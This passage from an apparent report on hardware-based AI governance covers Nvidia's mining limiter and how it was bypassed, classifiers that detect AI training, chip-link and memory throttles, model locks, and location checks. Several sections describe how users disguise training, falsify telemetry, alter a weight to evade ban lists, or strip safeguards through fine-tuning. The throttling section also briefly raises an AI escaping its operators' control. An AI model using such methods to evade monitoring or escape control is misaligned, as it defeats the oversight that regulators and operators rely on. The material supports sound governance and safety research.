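Keeping the limiter in place was harder. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would need only one altered driver to unlock every card. An Nvidia spokesman, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

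Nvidia itself undid the limiter within three weeks of the card's launch by releasing a test driver for developers that lacked part of the limiting code. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company withdrew the driver and blamed code "used for internal development". But the driver had no expiry date, and people who had downloaded it could keep using and sharing it. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

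A signature proves who issued a file, but not that the issuer meant to release it, so an accidental release could undo a licence check or any other rule in signed firmware.

Nvidia's repair applied only to new cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 needed a newer driver than the faulty one. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that Nvidia did not label these cards differently. Smith thought Nvidia had probably burned fuses in the chips to stop them from accepting old firmware, a protection that Petrie's firmware licence would also need. According to TechPowerUp (2021), the revised cards also limited mining more tightly, to about 21 million hashes a second from the start, whereas earlier cards began at 40 million and then slowed down.

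In late May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had first been sold without it, so this time the company labelled the limited versions "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people already owned would not change.

The limiter did not slow other kinds of work. In October 2021 Puget Systems, which builds professional workstations, compared two RTX 3070 cards that differed only in the limiter. The limited card was no slower in video editing, rendering or making 3D models from photographs, and was slightly faster, probably because individual chips vary. TechPowerUp found no difference in games.

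### What miners and owners said

Several miners told PCMag, a technology magazine, that the limiter had not stopped them from buying the cards, according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. Blake Teeter, who had about 95 GPUs, some 20 of them limited, called the limiter "pointless". Tim Tarshis had bought nearly 30 limited cards because they were easier to find, and had since restored them to 70–74% of full mining speed. A third miner mined a different coin with limited cards. NiceHash, a company that sells mining software, said that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all".

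These comments are weak evidence about the market as a whole, because the article quotes only miners who had bought limited cards and no one who decided against buying them. NiceHash also had a commercial interest in mining. But the comments do show why such a limit might fail even when it works technically. In a shortage, a card that mines at half speed may still be worth buying, and a miner can switch to a coin that the limiter does not restrict.

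Some ordinary buyers objected too. A commenter on TechSpot's *Nvidia reaffirms controversial stance against cryptomining with new 'Lite Hash Rate' cards* had prepaid for an RTX 3080 and planned to cover its cost by mining between games. This buyer intended to cancel and choose AMD if the card came with a limiter. A commenter on TechPowerUp objected to any "artificial limitations" in hardware or software. Others suspected that Nvidia mainly wanted to stop miners from reselling their cards to gamers, since mining cards without display outputs would be useless for games.

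In early 2022, hackers stole about a terabyte of files from Nvidia and threatened to publish a way around its mining limiter, according to TechPowerUp. That May, NiceHash announced that its software could restore full mining speed on some cards with the limiter (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022).

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia removed the limiter in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that an RTX 3080 Ti mining a similar coin went from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second with the new driver. The old driver had allowed 73% of full speed, not the intended half. That is within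 the range Tarshis had reported, which suggests that ordinary mining software already bypassed much of the limit.

The limiter lasted just under 20 months in all, and the revised version lasted about a year before NiceHash announced a full workaround. The people it restricted stood to gain perhaps a few dollars a day from each card. A government or company that wanted to train a forbidden AI model could spend far more on defeating a limit.

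### Recognising AI training on cooperative clusters

AI training is harder to recognise than Ethereum mining because it has no fixed algorithm. A developer can change the model, the software or the order of the work and still get a useful model. Researchers therefore use workload classification, in which software learns from examples to distinguish different kinds of computing jobs.

Cloud companies already collect many of the signals for billing and maintenance. Ansari lists power use and network traffic for a whole cluster, and how busy the accelerator cores and memory are in each machine. Another signal is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the operation that largely makes up AI models. O'Gara and colleagues add the number of chips working together, whether they run steadily near their maximum, and the pattern of messages between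 them.

No single signal is enough to identify AI training. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a constant 150 kilowatts. But as Ansari notes, a climate simulation or a financial model can also draw a lot of power for a long time.

Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, the basic designs of AI models. Ansari's source, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), describes a slightly different result, 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across the ten architectures. The classifiers learned from records of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs in the MIT Supercloud Dataset. Their task seems to have been to tell kinds of AI model apart, rather than to pick out AI training from everything else a data centre does. *Governing Through the Cloud* also warns that the result may not carry over to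 the largest AI workloads in commercial data centres.

The figure does not cover users who disguise their work, because the users in the dataset had no reason to. A classifier learns what training usually looks like, and a user who knows this can make a training run look like something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as an unsolved problem and mentioned customers who add noise to their computing patterns or split a job among several accounts or providers. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion.

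### Training in disguise

Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. It uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. The readings show how hard the chip is working but not what data or model it is processing. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a classifier to decide whether each GPU was training a model.

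They then acted as both evader and defender over five rounds, each time inventing ways to disguise training, testing them and retraining the classifier on the results. The early rounds confirm that a classifier's accuracy on cooperative users is a poor guide to how well it detects evasion. In the second round, a classifier trained only on undisguised work caught between 0% and 91% of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise.

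Retraining helped a great deal. The final classifier was 98.2% accurate when familiar disguises were included. To test it on new kinds of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari left each of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the unseen disguises averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when the average included disguises designed by someone who could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. Accuracy on the hardest of those fell to between 43% and 87%.

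Disguised jobs that used several GPUs were easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%, because GPUs that train a model together exchange data in distinctive ways. This is encouraging for detecting the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips, but the tests used no more than eight at a time.

Rahman and Tajdari think that physics favours those trying to detect training. Using a model takes one forward pass through the data. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text, and the extra energy has to show up somewhere. But energy measurements alone don't show how much text the chip processed. Running a model on three times as much text would use about the same energy as training, so the classifier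 still has to rely on patterns that a user can alter.

The monitoring system also has to receive true readings. These come from the operator's own software, and an operator who controls that software could send false readings or replay ones recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a working system would need chip-signed readings that the operator cannot alter, and a way to check that the monitoring software is genuine.

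A sensor outside the chip would avoid the need to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate when tested on models it had not seen before.

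Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, each time training a classifier on three and testing it on the one left out. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the remaining disguise 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule to catch that particular disguise, and another disguise might need another rule.

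Disguising a training job slows it down, even when the disguise works. In the same tests, disguise reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a job would have needed about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. That could deter a company that rents its chips by the hour, but perhaps not a government with chips to spare. To use the probe, an inspector would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, so their results don't yet show how well the method works on others.

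These systems only report what a chip seems to be doing. Rahman and Tajdari suggest connecting a classifier to hardware that slows forbidden work automatically, as Nvidia's limiter did, but mistakes would then matter more. Their classifier missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Suppose that 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs. At these error rates, the classifier would catch 99 of them but also flag about 300 permitted jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. An investigator could check each alarm, but an automatic limit would slow every flagged job. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

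### Limiting the links between chips

A control on the connections between chips needs no classifier. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so RAND proposed in 2024 to limit how many could do so at high speed, using a "fixed set". O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a group of chips that the maker authorises to work together, with fast links to one another but only slow links to anything outside the group. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as an added chip, and stop working if they find one.

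A company could use such a group for smaller training runs or to serve a finished model to customers, and nobody would have to monitor what it was computing. However, the control would limit a weather simulation just as it would a language model if the simulation needed fast links among more chips than the group contained.

Repairs are also awkward, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and somebody would have to authorise each replacement. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative with an adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator or other trusted body could then raise or lower the number of chips an owner may connect. This is more flexible than a fixed set, but it gives the regulator continuing power over chips it has already let the owner buy. Attackers could also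 target the message that raises the cap.

Encrypted links could enforce either version, because a chip without the right key could not read the others' messages. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its connection to the host computer. O'Gara and colleagues expect that the faster links between GPUs would need similar circuits, which makers may add anyway to protect customers' models from theft.

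The main objection is that training may come to need much less communication. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, and after every training step each group of chips has to share a two-byte correction for each weight, or 200 gigabytes in total. A link that carries 400 gigabytes a second would take half a second, while one that carries one gigabyte a second would take more than three minutes, making training impractically slow. But if the groups trained separately and combined their results only once every 500 steps, the slow link would add an average of just 0.4 seconds per step.

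Methods that work roughly like this already exist, and O'Gara and colleagues cite several. AI developers have reason to improve them anyway, because they want to train across data centres in different places. If the methods become good enough for the most capable models, a limit on links would do little more than inconvenience an owner with many separate groups. A regulator could lower the speed limit further, but that would also obstruct more ordinary work. Licences would be harder to evade, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, because they restrict each chip regardless of its location or connections.

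### Slowing the memory that language models need

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, Princeton University, July 2026) proposes a limit within the chip. The researchers looked for parts of a GPU that language models need more than other programs do. Restricting one of those parts slows language models more than other programs, and the chip does not have to recognise which programs are language models. The researchers were mainly concerned about an AI model escaping its operators' control, so they placed the limits where software on the machine could not reach them.

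Ma and colleagues tested ten possible controls on a simulated Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. The simulated chip ran calculations typical of three language models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. Of the ten controls, the researchers chose four. Three affect the L2 cache, which keeps recently used data on the chip, close to all the cores, so they don't have to fetch it from the slower main memory. The fourth affects "shared memory", a smaller and faster store inside each core. The table shows how much the models slowed down when each resource fell to one eighth of its normal level, or when the delay rose eightfold. Flip-flops are circuits that each store one bit.

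| Control | Speed lost in reading a prompt | Speed lost in generating text | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer delay before the L2 cache responds | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None |

A loss of 80% means that the work takes five times as long. The two stages respond differently because they use memory differently. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many words at once and uses the same data repeatedly, so it slows down if the cache is too small to hold that data. A longer delay affects this stage less because other calculations can run during the wait. When the model generates text, it produces one word or part of a word at a time, which leaves few other calculations to run during the wait, so a longer delay slows it greatly.

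An authority would therefore need at least two controls to slow both stages, though in principle it could slow just one stage. Servers often process many users' requests together, which makes the stages less distinct, because generating text for a large enough batch begins to load the chip in the same way as reading a prompt.

The controls would need little circuitry. Even 10,680 flip-flops would take only a few hundred thousand transistors, about as many as eight of the 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch design. The controls would also act quickly. The slowest needed about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect on the simulated chip. Ma and colleagues give this as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds, and either would be quick enough.

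The selectivity tests used six small sample programs for scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three cache controls slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language models. The shared-memory control also spared most of them, but it considerably slowed one physics simulation. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Six programs is a small sample, and a scientific program built around the same large matrix multiplications as a language model would probably slow down just as much, because the chip would be doing the same work.

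Ma and colleagues argue that software could do little to get around the limits, since their test programs already adapted well to the hardware. They did not test programs rewritten specifically for a restricted chip. An AI system could also switch to a smaller model that needs less memory. They would count this as a success for the limits, because the smaller model would be less capable.

The proposal still needs a trigger for slowing the chip. Ma and colleagues leave that to other researchers, but suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed order from a trusted authority. A detector would have to recognise dangerous behaviour, which is harder than recognising training. An owner might block an order, so a lapsed licence would be a more dependable trigger. The chip would then run language models slowly but still be useful for much other work, whereas RAND's licence would slow everything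 to 1%.

Nobody has built a chip with these controls. Ma and colleagues used a real A100 only to check that the calculations they chose were typical, and all their slowdown figures come from the simulator. Newer GPUs also depend heavily on memory, so Ma and colleagues expect them to respond similarly, but the exact figures may differ. The simulations covered only running finished models. Training involves many of the same large matrix multiplications as reading a prompt, so the same controls might slow it too, but that would need a separate test.

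## Restrictions on which models a device will run

A model restriction depends on which AI model is being run, so it is narrower than limits on mining, links between chips or memory, which apply equally to all programs of a given kind. A developer can lock a model to approved devices so that a stolen copy is useless on any other. Model restrictions also let an authority stop a device's owner from running unapproved models.

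Engineers have built working locks that prevent a model from running without a key. Researchers have proposed locks that limit which models a device will run, mainly to enforce an international agreement on AI. Only a device lock could affect open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the developer can no longer control them by withholding a key.

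### Locking a model to one device

A company that sells a model to run on customers' own hardware has to send them the weights, which they could then copy. The risk is greatest on phones and small embedded computers, where the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used ordinary administrator rights to recover every weight of three small models from an unprotected Nvidia Jetson board.

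Tessera is a design for a chip that keeps readable weights out of the shared memory. It works in five steps:

1. **Device key.** At the factory, the maker gives each device its own pair of keys. The public key goes into a certificate. The private key goes into fuses that only a secure part of the chip, the enclave, can read.

2. **Encryption.** The developer picks a random 256-bit key for the model and encrypts the weights with it.

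3. **Wrapping.** The developer encrypts the model's key with the public key of one customer's device. The package also contains a fingerprint of the certificate of the app that may use the model.

4. **Unwrapping.** The customer's operating system passes the package to the enclave, which decrypts it and checks the app's certificate. If the certificate matches, the enclave sends the model's key to a decryption circuit over a connection that the main processor cannot reach.

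5. **Decryption.** The accelerator requests the weights 64 bytes at a time. The circuit sits between the memory and the accelerator, decrypts each piece as it arrives and writes it to the accelerator's private memory.

If the device uses a 2,048-bit key, the wrapped key is only 256 bytes long. A developer with a million customers would therefore send one large encrypted file and a million tiny packages.

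To avoid slowing the accelerator, the circuit does most of its work before the data arrive. It joins a number unique to the model, $N$, to one derived from the memory address, $P$. It then encrypts the result with the model's key, $k$, and uses the output to unscramble the encrypted weights, $C$:

$$M = C \oplus \mathrm{AES}_k\!\left(N \,\|\, \lfloor P/64 \rfloor\right)$$

Here $M$ is the readable weights, and $\oplus$ flips each bit of $C$ where the matching bit of the AES output is 1. The circuit receives $P$ with the accelerator's request, so it can compute the AES output while the memory is still fetching $C$. The published formula would need to be changed for a real chip, because AES produces 16 bytes at a time and each 64-byte piece would need four different inputs. The developer would also have to know in advance which addresses the weights will occupy, because weights stored anywhere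 else would decrypt to noise.

Naskar projects that Tessera, a chip nobody has made, would reach 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed. On three existing processors, Naskar measured software encryption of 64 bytes at 4 to 17 nanoseconds and a fetch from memory at 39 to 72 nanoseconds, so the circuit should be ready before the data arrives. But the projection leaves out competition for the memory from other parts of the chip, and Naskar describes the projected speeds as upper bounds.

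A copied file won't work on a second device, just as a copied film wouldn't under CPRM. Tessera goes further than CPRM because the chip itself decrypts the file and never gives the key to ordinary software. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a weaker scheme for desktop computers, in which a security chip would release the key only on the licensed machine. The decrypted weights would then apparently be in ordinary memory, which is where Naskar found decrypted weights on the Jetson.

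Tessera keeps out the owner, among others. Naskar assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and can probe the memory chips, but who cannot open the processor or tamper with it at the factory. The design also relies on firmware to isolate the accelerator's private memory, and firmware flaws have undermined similar isolation before.

Anyone who extracts the weights from a single device can publish a copy that runs on any hardware. If the chance of this is one in 100,000 per device per year, about ten of every million devices in use would leak each year. The developer could refuse to send new keys to a leaking device but could not recall the published copy.

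### Encrypted models on accelerators people have built

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator with a command, SetWeight, for loading encrypted weights. A remote user checks the accelerator's certificate, establishes a shared key with it and sends the weights using SetWeight. The accelerator decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them before storing them in external memory. No command makes it output secrets unencrypted, so the user does not have to trust the computer that sends it instructions.

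Hua and colleagues built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange. The prototype ran four image-recognition models at most 3.1% more slowly than the unprotected version. Encryption can add so little delay because accelerators move data in large, regular blocks. A companion paper, *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), reports simulations in which memory protection designed for ordinary processors slowed an accelerator by 20–30%, while the paper's own version slowed it by less than 1%.

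The method also works on a commercial data-centre chip. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (*ASCEND-CC*, 2024) changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A so that it accepted encrypted models. The chip blocked the host computer's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything. This slowed a small language model by 0.91% and one with 8 billion weights by 0.028%. The change needed no new hardware, so a maker could in principle add such a lock to chips it has already sold.

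Nvidia sells a version of this protection as confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* puts its speed at up to 98% of normal. Nvidia tells developers that its B200 and B300 systems can protect one job across up to eight linked GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, which StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes as a first. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that Nvidia's partners would start to offer it in the second half of 2026. An Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, discussed the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

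A developer can use these products to release a model's key only to hardware that passes attestation. None of them restricts which models the hardware will run. SetWeight accepts any weights from any user who opens a session, and an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode will run whatever its customer loads.

Petrie and colleagues propose using the same kind of lock in diplomacy. Under "controlled deployment", a country with a leading model would encrypt it for particular chips in another country. The second country could use the model privately, and nobody could revoke its access, but it could not copy the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. The second country might welcome this usage control, because the alternative could be no access at all.

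A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits cannot load another model, so it needs no key or list to enforce the restriction. But nobody can correct the model on chips already sold, even if its developer learns that it gives dangerous advice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a milder option, chips that run finished models well but train new ones very inefficiently. It estimates that developing them would take one to four years, because people could probably adapt some of today's specialised chips for training.

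### Proposals to lock a device to approved models

The most direct proposal is in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper considers how governments could check compliance with an agreement to halt work on superintelligent AI. One of its 28 mechanisms is "Restricting chips to only run approved models", which is meant to stop chips from running models that could do the forbidden research themselves.

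Scher mentions lists of permitted models, lists of banned models and a limit on model size. Tests cannot reliably show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, which Scher sees as a reason to prefer a list of permitted models. But Scher gives these restrictions the lowest priority of the five mechanisms for monitoring chips. Scher notes that developers have no robust way to make a model safe enough to approve, and that the closest precedent, copy protection, has a poor record.

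Petrie and colleagues suggest a permitted list that would add to the baseline of jobs a FlexHEG chip lets its owner run without a licence. Authorities would sign particular jobs as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Owners who only served popular models might never need a licence, while developers would apply for one. However, such an approval would be permanent, and a model's dangers may emerge long after its release.

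Other designs require permission more often. Chandra and colleagues propose including the model's identity in each compute licence, along with the budget and dates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "workload approval", in which a regulator approves every job.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires accelerators in protected areas to run only signed code, including the small programs that perform operations such as multiplying matrices. The organisation that runs the accelerators decides which code to approve. The rule is meant to stop a hacked computer from extracting secrets. It does not by itself restrict which models can run, because the same signed program can multiply the weights of any model.

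### How a chip would check the list

To enforce a list of models, a chip must be able to identify the one it is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that the user declare, when loading a job, whether it is training or ordinary use and where in memory the weights are. The system software would then check the model. To compare it against a list, the software could compute a fingerprint of the weights, a number of perhaps 32 bytes that changes completely if any part of the file changes.

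A permitted model could come with a signed approval, so the chip would have to store only the approving authority's public key. A list of banned models is harder to maintain because the chip needs the whole list, and an owner who wants to run a newly banned model can decline the update unless the old list expires.

Large models complicate both lists. If a data centre splits a model across eight chips, each chip holds only an eighth of the weights, and another data centre may split the model differently. The authority would have to sign the pieces, or the chips would have to combine their fingerprints. The chips would also have to prevent anyone from changing the weights after the check.

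The declaration may also be false. A GPU multiplies tables of numbers, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether a table holds a model's weights or the temperatures in a weather simulation, so a user could declare a banned model as a simulation. To prevent this, the chip would have to require approval for every program or identify AI work by its pattern, and workload classifiers make errors.

### A banned list and a changed weight

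If a government bans the fingerprint of an open-weight model that it decides is dangerous, a user can evade the ban by changing one of the model's 8 billion weights very slightly. The model behaves as before, but its fingerprint is new, so the chip runs it.

The government would have to list 8 billion more fingerprints to ban every copy that differs from the original only in the last bit of one weight. At 32 bytes each, those fingerprints would fill 256 gigabytes, 16 times the size of the model, and a user could still avoid the list by changing two weights.

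A chip could instead look for weights similar to those of a banned model. This would catch slightly altered copies, but the chip would need reference data on every banned model. A determined user could also rewrite the model so that its weights looked unrelated while its answers stayed the same.

An exact list still works on people who are not trying to evade it. For example, if a developer withdrew a faulty medical model, the chips at a hospital that had missed the announcement would no longer run the model.

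### A permitted list and a student's model

A permitted list blocks a copy with one changed weight because nobody has signed that copy, and it blocks harmless changes for the same reason. If a student trains an approved model further on texts in a rare language, the first training step changes the weights, so the approval no longer applies. To compare 20 saved versions, the student needs the authority to sign all 20. Another student who builds a small model from scratch has no approved version to start from.

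Training changes a model's weights at every step, so nobody can sign each version in advance. A strict list of signed models would therefore prohibit training. An exemption for training would let the chip run unsigned weights, and users could claim it falsely.

The table compares the two lists, assuming that the chip matches exact fingerprints and that users declare their models honestly.

| Model | Banned list | Permitted list |
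|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a banned model | Blocked | Blocked |
| Banned model with one weight changed | Runs | Blocked |
| Banned model after further training | Runs | Blocked |
| Compressed copy of a permitted model | Runs | Blocked until signed |
| Merger of two permitted models | Runs | Blocked until signed |
| A student's own model | Runs | Blocked until signed |

People routinely compress models. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen would shrink the example file from 16 gigabytes to 4 and change its fingerprint. An authority could sign the most popular compressed versions, but people make many others to suit their own hardware.

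There are also many models to review. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If each review took one hour, 1,000 people working 2,000 hours a year would need a year to review two million models. Automated tests would be quicker, but as Scher describes, a model can pass a test and still have the ability the test was meant to detect.

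Users often store further training in an adapter, a small separate file that modifies the model as it runs. This leaves the approved main file unchanged, so a chip that checked only that file would not detect the modification. Petrie and colleagues also point out that people can build a larger system out of several models, each of which looks harmless to the chip that runs it. They think this would weaken limits on model size or ability without making them useless, because a system of separate parts usually performs worse than a single large model.

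They also describe signed "receipts" that record how a model was made, which could support a more flexible rule than a list of fingerprints. An authority could, for example, permit any model made by giving an approved one a little further training. This would let the student work without asking for signatures, but it would also let people remove a model's safeguards, since that too takes only a little training. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safeguards.

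### Open-weight models already in circulation

A device lock can stop certain chips from running a published model, but the model remains available and older chips have no lock. Small models can also run without a data-centre chip. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, whereas a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, more than six Nvidia H100s can hold. Locks on new data-centre chips could therefore make the largest open-weight models harder to use but would hardly affect small ones.

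Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless argues that hardware is the right place to govern open-weight models. People have already downloaded the models, no single country can stop them from spreading, and their built-in safeguards are easy to remove. Bans on distribution may push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers or unmonitored machines. But every user needs a chip, and very few companies design and make the advanced ones.

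The argument is also about fairness. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud regions, of which 30 offered GPUs. Most governments cannot train a leading model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can get AI they control. Rules built into the chip could let them keep downloading models while giving regulators some oversight.

Gomes adds that restricting downloads misses the point because Qi and colleagues also removed the safeguards of a closed model, using its owner's fine-tuning service. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a company that hosts a model can inspect fine-tuning requests and close the customer's account, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy.

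Gomes proposes three starting rules:

- Chips would produce signed records of training runs above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on chips that can attest to them, with no unauthorised copies.
- Chips would report regularly to an authority and lose some of their abilities if they failed to do so.

The rule against unauthorised copies would restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes writes that these rules would not. His claim is true of the training records. The copying rule also fits open-weight models badly, because their developers usually let anyone copy them. To enforce it, a chip would have to recognise the model, and a user could prevent that by changing one weight, as with a list of banned models.

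In discussing older chips, Gomes points out that governments phased out leaded petrol and the gases that damage the ozone layer over several years, by regulating new production first. But petrol has to be replaced once it is burned, whereas a model file does not wear out, and an old chip can run it for as long as the chip works.

### Which model ran, and what it did

Even a chip that identified every model correctly could not detect whether a model had done any harm. Chandra and colleagues write that attestation provides "facts, not semantics". It can establish that a certain model ran in a restricted environment and used a certain amount of computation, but, like a compute licence, it cannot reveal the customer's purpose. An approved model passes the same check whether the customer uses it to write a bank's fraud warning or a fraudulent email.

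This is a strong objection to approval as a way to prevent misuse. It matters less if the model itself is dangerous, as Scher fears with models that could do forbidden research, because it may be worth keeping such a model off the chip whatever the customer intends. An authority would still have to decide which models are that dangerous, without any help from the chip.

Attestation can also help establish responsibility after something goes wrong. GuardNN has a command that signs fingerprints of the weights, the input and the output together. Vinjam and Narukulla propose a similar certificate for each answer, which a court or an auditor could check without trusting the company's logs. In a dispute over medical advice, the certificate could show that the answer came from the approved model and not an altered copy, but it would not show whether the advice was negligent.

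Chandra and colleagues would divide the work in the same way. The hardware would report which model ran and how much computation it used, while an audit or a court-like process would decide whether anyone suffered harm. People could challenge and appeal that finding. If it stood, whoever deployed the model would forfeit a deposit to the people harmed. They expect this to work where the result is easy to observe, such as whether a power grid stayed up, but not for moderating an online community, where people may never agree on what counts as harm.

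## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification checks that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. This is useful for export controls, under which a company may be allowed to ship an advanced GPU to Malaysia but not to send it on to China. A chip can help someone estimate its location, even though it cannot distinguish a fraud warning from a fraudulent email. The most promising method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message.

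In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Such a check becomes a usage control only if it is combined with a rule that slows or stops a chip in the wrong place. Without that rule, a chip computes just as fast in Shenzhen as in Penang. The first version of the bill left room for such a rule, and later versions left less room.

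### Timing a chip's answer

The check uses a server at a known place, called a landmark, and works in three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

This is much the same challenge that a host computer sends a GPU in SPDM, with a stopwatch added. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 km in a second, and this signal had to go both ways. If $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time for the round trip, the chip's distance $d$ is at most

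$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2} = \frac{300{,}000 \times 0.010}{2} = 1{,}500 \text{ km}.$$

The chip is not in mainland China, because mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. One landmark can show only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle. A second landmark in another city gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

Real replies always take longer than light would need, because cables don't run straight, networks get congested, and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond widens the circle by 150 km. If congestion stretched the same chip's reply to 20 milliseconds, the circle would grow to 3,000 km and take in much of southern China, although the chip had not moved. An owner could also delay the reply on purpose, but that would only widen the circle. No owner can make a chip 3,000 km from the landmark answer in 10 milliseconds, because the signal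 needs at least 20 milliseconds to travel there and back.

The method works only if the reply comes from the chip, so it relies on the same protected key as attestation. Any computer with a copy of that key could answer in the chip's place. Whoever runs the landmark also has to be honest about where it is.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne also consider a tighter limit based on the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200,000 km a second. This would put the chip in the example within 1,000 km. But the limit depends on an assumption about the cable, so an owner with an unusually fast connection might beat it, though no one can beat the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum.

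Satellite navigation would be far more precise, to within a few metres in good conditions, but its signals rarely reach chips inside a data centre. Researchers have also faked these signals for about $200.

### Honest chips that answer late

Under the strict limit, a chip that is too far away never passes the check, but many that are close enough also fail. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might go through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The two cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the message would travel 11,050 km. A round trip on that route would take at least 110 milliseconds in fibre. A landmark that received a reply after that time could conclude only that the chip was within about 16,600 km, an area that covers most of the Earth.

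Based on some experiments with real response times, IAPS expects the strict limit to often reject chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time. Closer landmarks help because shorter routes tend to have smaller detours. How close they need to be depends on the nearest border. The Chinese port of Qingdao is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within two-thirds of a millisecond.

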